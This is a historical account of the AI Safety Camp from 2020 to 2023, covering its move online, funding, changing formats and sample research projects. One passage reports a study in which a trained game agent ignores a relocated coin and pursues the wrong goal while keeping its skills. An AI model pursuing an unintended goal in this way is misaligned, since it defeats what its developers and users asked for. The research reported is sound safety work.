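The organisers wrote that note next to a summary of conversations with participants who seemed more advanced, for example because they had published with a researcher at an AI safety organisation. These participants had mixed opinions of Madrid, and an experienced researcher and organiser concluded that the camp was "on the edge of fundable". The organisers were more positive in public, referring to "three successful European camps" in their call for applications to the next camp, in Toronto, which offered free room and board.

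## 2020 and 2021: the Toronto camp moves online and the next edition lasts months

In January 2020 the organisers were planning the first AI Safety Camp in North America, to be held in Toronto in early May. It offered early-career AI researchers and people hoping to move in from other fields the chance to do "real, publishable research" on technical or policy questions. SebK, presumably Sebastian Kosch, posted the call for applications on the EA Forum on 7 January. Kosch had been on a team in Madrid and was now one of seven organisers. Applications closed on 19 January, after an extension.

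The Long-Term Future Fund was paying for room and board. It had granted $29,000 for Toronto the previous November, its third grant to the camp, although Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, had recently had doubts. *May 2021* (2021), a later report on the fund's grants, quotes Habryka's assessment of the second grant, from August 2019. Habryka had been less certain of that grant than of any other recommended in the same round, mainly because there was little evidence of how well the previous two camps had gone, and also worried that participants were not getting enough feedback from experienced researchers. Before the Toronto grant, Habryka (2019) contacted more past participants, whose answers were mostly quite positive.

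The organisers budgeted $40,253 for the camp and recorded $40,014 in income, so the November grant cannot have covered everything. Some of the August grant may also have gone towards Toronto. The EA Forum page gives a total of $180,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, and the four grants it lists would add up to that if the August one was $41,000.

### The move online

The organisers' statistics document labels AISC4 "Virtual (Toronto pivot)" but does not give a date or reason for the change. The organisers must have decided to move online between mid-January, when they were still taking applications for Toronto, and 1 May, when the online camp began. The reason was evidently the COVID-19 pandemic, but this is inferred from the timing and from what other organisers were doing.

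Collision, a technology conference due to take place in Toronto that June, also moved online, Global News reported in *Collision tech conference cancels in-person Toronto event over COVID-19 fears*. In May, the Center for Human-Compatible AI held its annual workshop online for the first time in four years. CHAI (2020) attributed the change to COVID-19 and reported about 150 attendees, up from 90 the year before. An AI safety "unconference", whose participants set the programme, was due to meet at the former EA Hotel in Blackpool. Its organiser moved it online because of the pandemic, keeping more or less the same format but with shorter days (*I am excited to announce Web-TAISU! May 13-17, 2020*, 2020).

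The AI Safety Camp organisers kept their format too. This was easier because teams had always prepared online, so only the last ten days had to move online. If the AISC4 teams prepared for seven weeks, as teams did before Prague, they would have started in mid-March, just as the pandemic was closing borders.

### Ten days in video rooms

The organisers accepted 32 of 36 applicants, and 24 took part. Madrid had drawn 69 applicants, but the fall probably had little to do with the camp going online, since the deadline came before the pandemic had disrupted much travel. The participants worked in six teams with an average of four members, the size most participants in Prague had wanted.

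Participants in AISC4 joined teams, prepared together over several weeks, and then worked together from Friday 1 May to Sunday 10 May in rooms on Lifesize, a video-calling service. They still had to clear ten days in a row, which meant six days off for anyone with an ordinary job, but they spent them at home instead of with their teammates. The organisers have not published a timetable, so it is unclear how many hours people worked or whether there were days off and Hamming circles, as in Gran Canaria.

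One of the six teams wrote a detailed account of its research, including what went wrong. *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* (Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, 2020) examines systems that learn from human feedback what counts as success, an approach used because many tasks are hard to score with a fixed formula. The team tested whether existing methods still worked in situations the system had not seen in training. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically, so a system cannot succeed by memorising them.

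The team chose four of the games and generated 2,000 recordings of play for each, some skilful and some poor. They then trained models to judge play, using between nine and 1,000 of these recordings. The models learned something, but their scores sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the real ones, and agents trained to get high scores from them played very badly. The team plotted the scores and found that a model tended to give low marks to the start of a game and higher marks to whatever came later, so it had apparently learned little about the game itself.

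By July, more than two months after the camp, the three were still checking their code and considering whether to start again with an older method. Their write-up had gaps marked "TODO" in place of summaries and plots. They had realised partway through that "the project would be a long one" and had stopped to build better tools for running experiments. They had also hesitated to email other researchers, then found them very willing to help. One researcher, Adam Gleave, sent an unpublished paper and its code, which the team spent a few days trying to use without success.

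At least one other team needed more than ten days. AI Safety Camp reports that three of the four people studying goal-directedness (what it means for a system to pursue a goal) kept working together after the camp. One of them, Adam Shimi, was working on the subject before applying, and Remmelt Ellen thinks Shimi would probably have written roughly as much without the camp.

### The unspent Toronto money

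Without a venue to pay for, the organisers spent only $11,162 on AISC4, or $465 per participant. That left $28,852, and they used it for the next edition, which received no new funding:

| | AISC4 | AISC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned budget | $40,253 | $13,433 |
| New funding | $40,014 | $0 |
| Carried over from the previous edition | $0 | $28,852 |
| Spent | $11,162 | $10,191 |
| Left over | $28,852 | $18,660 |
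| Cost per participant | $465 | $463 |

AI Safety Camp does not break down its spending, so it is hard to say how an online camp of 24 people spent $11,162. But the totals show that the organisers could run a four-month edition online for about the same price as a ten-day one.

### Four months in 2021

AISC5 ran from 23 January to 30 May 2021, just over 18 weeks. Ellen and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill returned as organisers from AISC4. Max Chiswick, from the team that had struggled with the video games, joined them, along with Rebecca Baron and Richard Möhn.

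The organisers planned this edition to be virtual and changed the order of work. Participants in different countries first discussed ideas and settled on a research proposal, then prepared online as a team. They did much of the research in "intensive coworking sprints", short periods set aside for working together, and presented their results over a final weekend online. These sprints replaced the longer ten-day one, and between them people could fit the work around a job or a degree.

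It is unclear how many hours AISC5 took. The earliest published figures, in *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open*, are for the following edition, when the organisers asked for an hour on a normal workday and seven on a weekend sprint day. AISC5 may have had a different schedule. A researcher who interviewed past participants in early 2022 put the work at about a hundred hours, which is no more than ten long days at a residential camp plus the preparation.

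People seem to have found this format easier to commit to. The organisers interviewed 28 of 39 applicants and accepted 23, of whom 22 took part. Eight of the 32 people accepted for AISC4 had dropped out, as had 12 of the 40 accepted for Madrid. Some of the difference may come from how dropouts were counted. In the earlier editions, people could drop out during several weeks of preparation before the camp began, while in AISC5 that preparation was part of the camp.

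AISC5 almost certainly had six teams, not the 12 listed in the statistics document. The organisers' summary, which the EA Forum dates to 28 June 2021, describes six teams with 23 members in total. The recorded number of participants is 22, which fits if the organisers didn't count their colleague Chiswick, who was one of the 23. Twelve teams would have averaged fewer than two people each. The same mistake affects the organisers' total for the first ten editions, which should be about 128 teams instead of about 134.

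One AISC5 team used the same set of games as Chiswick's team the year before and got much further. Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator, wanted to show that an AI agent can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. In one game, CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin that is normally at the end of the level. After the team trained an agent and moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored the coin. By late June the team had a paper out and a place at a workshop of ICML, a major machine learning conference.

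This does not prove that the longer format worked better, since the two teams asked different questions and the second may have picked an easier one. Other AISC5 teams had not finished by the end of May. One tried to divide neural networks into parts with separate functions, to make them easier to understand, but ran out of time before fitting the pieces together. Most of the six teams planned to continue.

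Two teams had a research mentor. Michael Cohen advised a team trying to build a version of a cautious learning agent that Cohen had described in an earlier paper. David Reber, a member of that team, received $3,273 from the Long-Term Future Fund for this work, although the camp itself raised nothing for AISC5.

### Staying online after the first year

The organisers gave no public explanation for staying online in 2021 either, but the pandemic is again the most likely reason. They would have been planning AISC5 in the second half of 2020, when nobody could count on bringing people from several countries together in January. The Long-Term Future Fund reported in 2021 that the pandemic had also made it harder over the previous year to run SPARC, a programme for gifted high-school students.

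Lack of money is a less convincing reason. The $28,852 left over from Toronto was more than the Madrid camp's total cost of about €21,000, so the organisers could probably have afforded another residential camp of that size somewhere inexpensive.

The pandemic explains why AISC5 was online, but the organisers chose to make it four months long. They could have repeated the ten full-time days of AISC4, whereas they probably had little choice about moving online in 2020. Their reasons for the longer format are guesswork. They may have thought that ten days of video calls were too tiring, or that teams needed longer to get results, as Chiswick knew from experience. They may also have seen less reason to keep the work in one block once nobody was travelling to it.

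AISC5 ran for 18 weeks and ended with a weekend of presentations instead of a camp. This was risky because several Prague teams had lost momentum during just seven weeks of remote preparation. Participants rated their own productivity almost exactly the same as in AISC4, so the extra months did not noticeably raise or lower it.

Participants interviewed in early 2022 tended to think they would prefer working remotely to meeting in person, though they had not tried both. In April 2019, Habryka had the impression from reviews of earlier camps that conflict between people had affected many participants, and thought a serious conflict was the most likely way for a residential camp to do real harm. Online editions avoided this problem. But no organiser is on record as giving participants' preference or the risk of conflict as a reason for holding AISC5 online.

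The organisers still wanted to meet in person. In April 2021, while AISC5 was running, the fund paid them $85,000 for "a virtual and physical camp". Before recommending the grant, Habryka had surveyed some past participants. A few reported very substantial benefits, none had noticed serious harm, and everyone thought the camp had been at worst slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done. Habryka also thought that newcomers had few similar programmes to choose from. But the old concern about mentorship remained, and as far as Habryka could tell, the camp had not improved much there since 2019.

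## 2022: mentors propose the topics, and a small camp returns to Prague

For the sixth edition, the organisers stopped asking participants to come up with topics. Established researchers proposed open problems and agreed to supervise work on them, and applicants chose which one to work on. AISC6 ran online from 15 January to 5 June 2022. Its organisers were Remmelt Ellen, Kristi Uustalu, Sai Joseph and Adam Shimi, who had been on the AISC4 team studying goal-directedness.

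Shimi announced the edition in November 2021. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open* listed John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo among the mentors. Armstrong had commented on teams' proposals at the first camp. Wentworth was an independent researcher. When he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2021, four of its six managers gave his application the highest possible score.

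Shimi recommended the camp to people who were convinced alignment mattered but did not yet feel they had enough "research taste" to choose problems themselves. They did not need advanced maths. Some projects required no particular skills, and others needed unusual ones, such as history or evolutionary genetics.

*Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open* gives a schedule of one hour per workday and seven hours per weekend sprint day. Over 20 weeks, that came to about 100 weekday hours, plus 14 for every full sprint weekend. The real total was probably lower, since the five months included introductions at the start and planning for further work at the end. The organisers also ran talks on the main ideas in the field, how alignment research works and how to find a job or funding.

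Barnes mentored Marius Hobbhahn and Eric Landgrebe, who surveyed people about ways of settling disagreements over values. A NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety accepted their paper. Another team studied how language models could help alignment researchers and, as part of that project, asked researchers which software they used.

### Nearly six times as many applicants

The organisers received 229 applications, up from 39 for AISC5. They interviewed 81 people and accepted 49, about a fifth of applicants, compared with more than half in 2021. They ended up with 45 participants in 13 teams, one of which had a single member and stopped.

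Well-known mentors probably attracted some of these people, and others may have applied because they no longer needed an idea of their own. The mentors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising appeal from the winter of 2023–24, gives 219 team applications for 2023 and 222 for 2024. By then project leads, most of them much less well known, had replaced the mentors, yet the number of applicants had hardly changed. If famous names had been the main attraction, that number should have dropped. The mentors may still have made the camp better known in 2022, which could have kept applications up in later years.

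More people were also trying to enter the field, as Ellen pointed out in a May 2022 comment on Charlie Steiner's *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), an outside assessment of the programme. Introductory courses such as AGI Safety Fundamentals now existed, and people who had completed one could come to the camp for a first project. The camp may have become better known too. Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, made a video about the AISC5 team whose agent ignored the coin, though it may have come out too late to affect applications.

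Steiner estimated from the number of applicants that more than 2,000 people wanted to try alignment research, guessing that only 10 to 20 per cent of them would have the time and motivation to apply. With 229 applicants, that guess puts the total between about 1,100 and 2,300, so the camp probably had plenty of potential participants, whatever its format.

### The organisers' reasons for using mentors

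Ellen's comment, written while AISC6 was still running, also explained the new format. Ellen wrote that participants at the first camp already knew the field quite well and could submit proposals and form teams around them. Later editions admitted people who had spent less time considering which problems to work on. The organisers mostly gave teams a list of willing mentors after the teams had chosen a topic, and at most a few teams per camp found a mentor who suited them. For AISC6, the organisers "finally rearranged and refined the format to serve our mentors better".

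Serving the mentors' interests could get participants the help they lacked, because researchers are more likely to make time for a problem they want solved than for a stranger's proposal. Having mentors propose the topics also removed a difficulty the organisers had faced in Gran Canaria, where they could not look for specialists until the teams had topics.

Earlier feedback supports part of this account. Participants in AISC4 and AISC5 rated mentors and feedback at 3.72 and 3.58 out of 5, among their lowest scores. They rated topic generation higher, at 4.11 and 4.06. They had noticed the lack of mentors but did not seem to think their topics were a problem. The topics may still have been poor, since beginners who cannot tell a good question from a bad one may be satisfied with either.

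The organisers also knew that Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund had suggested that a lack of mentorship could explain some of the problems with the camp's research. He had noticed that no alignment researchers seemed to have commented on the Prague teams' work. The fund was helping to pay for AISC6, so it would have made sense for the organisers to respond to his criticism, but Ellen did not give it as a reason for having mentors propose the topics.

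### Steiner's doubts

Steiner, an independent alignment researcher with a PhD in physics, had interviewed a sample of participants and mentors early in 2022, none of them from AISC6. Steiner also tried to reach the organisers, but Ellen misunderstood the request and later apologised.

Before the interviews, Steiner estimated that 35 per cent of the camp's value came from "signalling", or letting people show their abilities to future employers and collaborators, 25 per cent from research results and 15 per cent from learning. After the interviews, Steiner attributed 35 per cent to testing whether the work suited people, 30 per cent to signalling and 15 per cent to research results. Participants had been excited about their projects, but they knew the camp was short and mostly wanted to produce something they could be proud of. Ellen thought the new weights were about right for the first five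 editions.

Mentors mattered less than Steiner had expected. Most, understandably, did not put in many hours. The participants made the decisions, and the mentor was more like "an occasional shoulder angel" who also proofread the final report.

Steiner suspected that the organisers had switched to mentors' topics because some teams had picked bad projects and run into trouble. The new topics would probably be better, but Steiner was not sure that this would outweigh the effect on how engaged the mentors and teams were, since people may care less about a question someone else has chosen.

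Steiner saw other possible drawbacks to closer supervision. A good result would be weaker evidence of the participants' own ability, particularly in conceptual work. It might be just as hard to predict how long the mentors' ideas would take as the participants' own. A mentor and a team might also produce more research in total if they worked on different topics.

The interviews provide good evidence about the old arrangement but little about the new one. In the earlier editions, a mentor usually joined after the team had chosen its topic, too late to help with the decision on which the founders had most wanted expert advice.

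### Ellen's reply

Ellen agreed with much of this. Ellen thought supervision definitely did not increase total research over the five months of an edition, compared with letting mentors and participants work separately, and that its effect over the following decades was very uncertain. Ellen guessed that mentoring was somewhat more likely to increase the total than to reduce it, compared with giving teams quick comments on a proposal and a draft.

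Ellen expected this benefit mainly in established research areas and thought mentors would make teams less likely to change the direction of the field. In 2018, the founders had accepted a similar bias towards incremental work.

Ellen reported how AISC6 was going but did not directly answer the worry about engagement. Half or more of the teams had ended up exploring different angles from those their mentors had planned. This suggests that they were not just following their mentors' instructions, although they may have changed course because the original plan did not work or because nobody was holding them to it. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience, and three others were somewhat to very positive. Ellen thought that about two participants would probably continue working with their mentor afterwards.

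The two also discussed whether the camp should grade participants to help employers choose between them. Steiner thought public grades would create bad incentives and hurt people's feelings for little gain. In the early days, the organisers had considered evaluating participants so that they could recommend some to senior researchers, but decided this would make people feel watched and encourage them to compete.

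### How participants rated their mentors

The feedback forms from the three online editions allow a limited test of both views:

| | AISC4 | AISC5 | AISC6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 22 | 45 |
| Forms | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Mentors and feedback (out of 5) | 3.72 | 3.58 | 4.11 |
| Own productivity (out of 5) | 3.33 | 3.32 | 3.53 |
| Satisfaction with the camp (out of 5) | 3.83 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
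| Communication and information (out of 5) | 4.56 | 4.36 | 3.95 |
| Likely to recommend the camp (out of 10) | 8.44 | 8.21 | 8.68 |

The score for mentors rose by about half a point, as Ellen would have hoped after giving every team a mentor from the start. But fewer than half of the AISC6 participants filled in the form, compared with nearly everyone the year before. If the 26 who did not reply would have given their mentors an average of about 3.2, the true score would have been no higher than in AISC5. This is quite possible, since people who are disappointed or have lost touch with their team are less likely to reply. The organisers had also been much more selective, so AISC6 participants may have been better at using a mentor.

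Even a real improvement would fit what Steiner's interviewees said. They had found mentors valuable when the mentors put in the hours, and the AISC6 mentors may have put in more hours because they had proposed the problems themselves.

Participants rated their own productivity slightly higher than before, so there is no sign that the assigned topics did much harm to engagement. But the organisers dropped the question about topic generation because the mentors had picked the topics, so there is no way to compare how participants felt about a mentor's topic with how earlier participants had felt about their own.

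At least one participant, a 61-year-old novelist with a PhD in symbolic AI, came because of a mentor's topic. The novelist joined a team designing a tabletop role-playing game about alignment, based on an idea of Kokotajlo's. In a comment under *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, the novelist reported making friends and learning a great deal, mostly about how little they had known. The novelist had little prospect of becoming a researcher but hoped to use the experience in writing for the public.

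At AISC6, Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall studied modularity, the tendency of some networks to develop parts with separate functions. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, the project later received $125,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Bushnaq later joined Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, where ideas from AISC6 still influenced the research two years later. In a comment under *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, Bushnaq credited AISC6 with getting them into the field.

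But an Apollo researcher who took part in AISC6, apparently Bushnaq again, also gave a reason to doubt that the camp needed established researchers to propose its topics. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), this person reported looking briefly at the projects that leads had proposed for that year's edition and being surprised to find them no worse on average than those of 2022. Another AISC6 participant commented that only mentoring capacity limited the size of an online camp. The organisers later gave mentors' limited time as one reason for preferring project leads.

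### An invitation-only camp at Louti

The organisers held the seventh edition in person at Louti, near Prague, from 9 to 18 October 2022. It was for people who already had some research experience.

In May, Ellen had described a plan for about six "research spaces". Past participants and reviewers with some experience facilitating research would invite independent researchers to work with them on a neglected subject. The edition would run for about two months, from September to October.

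Steiner had pointed out that the organisers could gradually make a camp more like a research lab, for example by making projects longer, paying people more or selecting them more strictly. Ellen placed AISC7 nearer the lab end of that range. Ellen expected research results to account for 35 per cent of the value of future residential editions and testing fit for 15 per cent, the reverse of the weights for the earlier camps.

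This was also an argument for meeting in person. Steiner's interviewees had not much minded working remotely, but many of them had done machine learning projects. Ellen wondered whether online editions might suit that kind of work, while conceptual research might go better "through spontaneous chats and flip-chart scribbles". The Long-Term Future Fund had agreed more than a year earlier to pay for a residential camp, so this was not the original reason for AISC7.

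The camp was about half the size Ellen had described, with eleven people at Louti, one more working remotely, and three spaces instead of six. Uustalu and Ellen organised it and collected feedback only in conversation.

The best-documented work from the camp was about whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a human range of abilities, can ever be safe in the long run. Forrest Landry argued that it cannot, and published a series of essays around the time of the camp, including one the day after it ended. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* lists two later grants for this project from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, of $170,000 and $135,000.

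Other researchers were less impressed. When a critic remarked that most scientists would consider Landry's writing crankery, Ellen defended the argument in the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, but admitted sharing some of the essays before they were polished enough. A camp that explores neglected ideas will probably get divided reactions like this, and the grants show only that one funder thought the idea worth pursuing.

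The organisers also list under AISC7 a journal paper on AI systems that have to balance several objectives. The project had begun at AISC5, so only a small part of the work can have come from the ten days at Louti.

Under Ellen's plan for AISC7, the person who chose a subject would also choose the people and do the research with them. Project leads have done much the same since 2023, so in this respect AISC7 was closer to later editions than to AISC6. The organisers have not named AISC7 as a source of the later format and may have arrived at it separately.

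### FTX and the end of the residential camps

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, less than a month after the participants left Louti. The organisers did not pay the stipends they had promised the participants, and gave FTX's collapse as the reason.

They also had to consider whether FTX's creditors might want back the money the Future Fund had given the camp by July. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that some grantees feared a "clawback", in which a bankrupt company recovers payments made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. In February 2023, FTX asked people who had received its payments to return them by the end of the month, but it did not mention the Future Fund's grantees directly.

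The camp's money had arrived more than 90 days before the bankruptcy, but US law also lets creditors pursue some older payments. The organisers therefore froze $255,000 to cover possible claims, as they explained in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*. In early 2023 they applied unsuccessfully to Open Philanthropy for a grant to replace the FTX money. The shortage later forced them to freeze salaries.

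The organisers never held another residential camp, but they do not seem to have decided against it straight away. In May 2022, Ellen expected an online edition every year, with residential ones in Europe, the US and the Asia-Pacific region. So when the organisers invited applications for *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, they may only have been continuing the online part of that plan.

The organisers were more explicit by the winter of 2023–24, when they wrote in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that they might restart the in-person version if they raised enough money, depending also on an outside evaluation of whether it had more impact than the online one. They added that the online format let them spend money on people's work instead of venues and plane tickets. AISC7 had cost about $2,000 per participant, excluding stipends. The organisers did not describe it as a failure, and most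 likely did not repeat it because they lacked money and were unsure whether meeting in person was worth the extra cost.

Arb Research carried out the evaluation they were waiting for, but it could not easily settle the matter. In the comments under *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, its author expressed more trust in the data from AISC4 to AISC6 than in the data from the earlier, residential camps. Those camps had probably attracted people who were already unusually interested in AI safety, when fewer people had heard of it. One former participant said the camp's main benefit had been encouragement to start doing research, and guessed that this worked "20x better in person", though perhaps only a quarter of their cohort had needed it.

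## 2023: project leads propose the work and recruit the teams

The organisers of AISC8 received applications from 22 would-be project leads and admitted 14. On 5 January 2023, they published the 14 projects and invited people to join them. Each lead had written their project's proposal and would work on the project with a team.

According to *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, the teams were to start on 4 March and present their results on 17 and 18 June, so the January start date in the organisers' statistics must refer to recruitment. The research lasted about 15 weeks, roughly as long as in later editions.

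Jeremy Gillen wanted to study "soft optimization", or ways of getting an AI system to pursue a goal without taking it to extremes. Koen Holtman's team would work on policy proposals for regulating high-risk AI, and Karl von Wendt's would write stories about how AI could get out of control. Two of the leads, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, were also organisers. Jacob Pfau, who led a project on whether language models can learn to describe themselves truthfully, had been on the AISC5 team whose agent ignored the coin.

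### How a lead differs from a mentor

The mentors of AISC6 had also proposed topics, but they mostly advised from outside. A lead does the same kind of work as everyone else on the team and also tracks its progress. If the plan fails, the lead, who cares most about the original idea, decides what to do next. Teams can still change direction, as many AISC6 teams did under their mentors.

Linsefors thought leading a project was much easier than mentoring. In a January 2024 comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, she wrote that leads could give their teams general advice if they wanted, but mainly had to plan one project and carry it out. She admitted that it was "not a trivial question" how inexperienced leads could succeed with inexperienced teams. She answered that the organisers made leads write a plan in advance and take an active part in the work. This took more of the leads'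 time than mentoring would have, but she thought it largely made up for their inexperience.

Feedback from the 2018 camp near Prague partly supports this. Participants complained about vague topics and about teams that nobody kept going, and a lead with a written plan would have dealt with both complaints.

Leads could shape their teams quite freely. Nicholas Kees Dupuis led *Cyborgism*, a project on ways to combine human thinking with language models. The team was nearly half the size of the whole Prague camp, with 11 members besides the lead, plus four outside collaborators. It split its work into six smaller projects.

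### Who chose the team members

In AISC8, the organisers first filtered the applications, then the project leads interviewed applicants and picked their teams. Applications closed on 19 January, and the last decisions were due about six weeks later, on 1 March. The leads had the final say. When someone asked about joining two projects, an organiser replied that both leads would have to accept that person separately.

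Some projects were far more popular than others. One commenter on the announcement noticed that many people were applying to Michael Ivanitskiy's project on how transformers, a type of AI model, search for solutions. The commenter expected most of them to be turned away and offered to lead a similar project so that more people could take part. If the organisers accepted offers like this, it might explain why they recorded 16 teams for an edition that had started with 14 projects.

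For AISC9, which ran from January to April 2024, the organisers stopped filtering applications and had project leads review them directly. The organisers would help only if a project received an overwhelming number. AI Safety Camp therefore told applicants to write with the lead of their favourite project in mind. Leads had from 1 to 22 December to interview applicants, and an applicant could hear from several leads.

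This meant more work for leads, and applicants had more to read because there were 29 proposals instead of 14. Nicky Pochinkov, one of the leads, wrote short summaries of all of them to help applicants choose. By late January only 26 projects were under way, and the other three may have failed to attract suitable people.

### The yearly cycle

AISC8 began recruiting team members in January and started work in March. The organisers moved everything about two months earlier for AISC9, and have kept roughly the same calendar since. Linsefors set it out month by month in AI Safety Camp's plans for AISC10:

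| Month | Organisers | Leads | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Plan the edition | | |
| September | Open applications for leads | Submit proposals | |
| October | Comment on the proposals | Revise their proposals | |
| November | Publish the accepted proposals | Start receiving applications | Read the proposals and apply |
| December | Help leads with recruitment | Interview applicants and choose a team | Attend interviews |
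| Mid-January to mid-April | Provide a start and an end to the programme | Lead the project and work on it | Work on the project |

For AISC9, leads had until 6 October to apply and until 3 November to finish revising, while for AISC11 the deadlines were 28 September and 19 October.

The organisers did most of their work on the projects in October. In its call for AISC9 leads, AI Safety Camp guaranteed everyone who applied on time at least one individual call about their proposal. The organisers, and sometimes previous leads, then commented on the proposal. They decided only after the applicant had been able to revise it, so a rough first draft did not count against anyone. Once the edition began, they mostly left the leads to run their own projects. "Your project is totally in your hands," they wrote, adding that they were "just there at the start".

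Linsefors called this feedback the biggest bottleneck in the system, because every proposal received individual comments. But for AISC8, about ten times as many people had applied to join a team as to lead one. With the leads handling team applications, the organisers could spend more time on the project plans, which affected everyone who joined a project.

### What a lead has to provide

Leads write their proposals on a template. In a version used after AISC9, AI Safety Camp asked for a summary of 50 to 200 words, followed by a longer description of the project. It asked leads to explain how success would reduce the risk from advanced AI, and what would have to be true about AI or society for this to work. It also asked them to list the steps, starting with the first, and say what they would do if something went wrong. It suggested describing the most and least ambitious versions of the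 project, which gives a team something to fall back on if time runs short.

In the proposal, project leads must state what the team will have produced by the end, such as a paper, a blog post or a piece of software, and whether the project could do any harm. They also specify the team's size, normally three to five people including the lead, and the skills its members need. Leads can ask for skills they lack. They can delegate jobs such as scheduling meetings, but must be ready to take over if the other person doesn't do them.

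The organisers ask leads to write their proposals for potential team members, so someone deciding whether to spend three months on a project can read much the same plan that the organisers approved. In the early camps, people often joined teams knowing only the broad topic.

The organisers judged each AISC9 proposal on how it might make the world safer, whether a remote team could finish it in three months, what harm it could do, and whether the lead had enough skill and time. They would reject a project they thought would advance AI capabilities more than safety. They accepted most proposals, turning down about a third of those aimed at restricting AI development, which Ellen handled, and a fifth of the others, which Linsefors handled. They later listed not being selective enough among the ways the programme could fail.

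In 2023, the organisers promised AISC8 applicants an "experienced" lead, but dropped the word when recruiting for AISC9. They still required leads to have some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or a research internship at an AI safety organisation.

For AISC11, AI Safety Camp added a separate rule for projects that try to stop harmful AI development. Their leads had to have overseen similar work or have a solid plan to recruit people who had. For instance, someone who wanted to help tech workers bargain collectively would need experience doing that, and a year of a PhD would be of little use.

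In AISC8, the organisers expected everyone, including leads, to work at least 10 hours a week. They halved this to five for AISC9, although leads could prefer applicants who had more time. Five hours a week for 15 weeks is 75 hours, slightly less than ten full days at a residential camp. For AISC10, the organisers required leads to work at least 10 hours a week, and by AISC11 the same minimum applied to team members. Leads could take on two projects in AISC9 but only one from AISC10 onwards.

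### SatisfIA, from proposal to paper

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, led one of the AISC9 projects. Most designs for AI agents have them maximise a score. Heitzig thought this was unsafe for a powerful agent unless the score measured exactly the right thing, and wanted to design agents that aim for an acceptable range instead. Heitzig's *SatisfIA* (2023) gives the example of an AI butler asked for 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C. The butler may take up to ten minutes and spend up to $1, and must succeed at least 95 per cent of the time. A maximising butler would make as much tea as it could, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

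Heitzig had started on the idea before applying to the camp. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a bachelor's student's internship under Heitzig, which had already produced a blog post, an academic report and some code. The two had tried agents that learn by trial and error, but the learning methods caused problems that had little to do with the idea.

The organisers were due to publish the accepted proposals on 10 November 2023. The next day, Heitzig advertised the project on LessWrong and asked readers to apply for "project #21" on the camp's website. Heitzig wanted to recruit three people, and planned to design agents, test them in simple simulated environments and publish the results in blog posts and an academic paper. Other leads also posted about their projects on LessWrong.

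By spring 2024 the project had grown to about a dozen people working a few hours a week, according to SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*. It was also part of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), and it is unclear how many members joined through each programme. SatisfIA later described a team of about 15 volunteers who worked in overlapping groups of two or three. They included computer science students, a student of moral science, a video game developer and Sai Joseph, apparently the same person who had helped organise AISC6.

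The team published its first post on 29 April 2024, the day after the camp's last scheduled presentations. The members said they were still exploring, had no clear conclusions and disagreed about what they had found. The post became the first of five in SatisfIA's series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. By then Heitzig had set the learning problems aside and switched to planning, in which the agent starts with a model of its world and uses it to predict the results of its actions.

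The academic paper, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), followed in August. It describes an agent in a simplified world with a limited number of situations, none of which can recur. The agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The user gives it a range of acceptable averages for one or more measurements, such as the amount of tea and its cost, and the agent first works out which averages it can achieve.

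With a single measurement, the agent first picks an action for other reasons, such as its having few side effects. If that action would push the average too high, the agent sometimes takes a different action that brings it down. After each step, it sets a new target that it can still reach. Dima and colleagues prove that this agent will meet the original target on average, provided the target was achievable to begin with. The guarantee does not cover each attempt, so one cup of tea could still overflow. They suggest reducing this risk by choosing actions with less variable results.

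Heitzig wrote the paper with Simon Dima, who was at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, and two independent researchers, Simon Fischer and Joss Oliver. Heitzig supplied the basic idea, the method and the software, and all four contributed to the mathematical analysis or the writing. This is close to what the organisers expect of a lead, who should direct the project and do some of the work.

SatisfIA produced the posts and the paper that Heitzig had promised, although the paper came out more than three months after the edition ended. The project does not show how well the format works with less experienced leads, because Heitzig had already supervised a student and spent time on the problem, and so was much better prepared than someone a year into a PhD might be. Heitzig would probably have continued the work without the camp, but with fewer people to help.

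### The organisers' reasons

When they announced AISC8, the organisers explained how the lead format worked but not why they had adopted it. They gave four reasons in a fundraising appeal in December 2023, after running one edition with leads and while recruiting for another. These may have been their reasons from the start, but in the appeal they also needed to persuade donors that the format was good.

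They said that having leads allowed closer guidance for every team. The organisers could help a lead plan a project of a sensible size, and the lead could then help the rest of the team through the research. This guidance does not depend on working online, since the organisers could give leads the same help before a residential camp and might find it easier to keep in touch with them during one.

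The organisers also thought leads were better at judging applicants. Reviewing team applications had taken more time than any other part of running the camp, and reviewers had often been unsure whether someone suited a project that needed particular skills. Leads usually knew whom they would want to work with for three months, and could ask questions specific to the project. This also seems the most likely reason the organisers stopped filtering applications after AISC8, since filtering had left them with some of that work. Leads could also choose teams for a residential camp, but they can search more widely for unusual skills if nobody has to travel.

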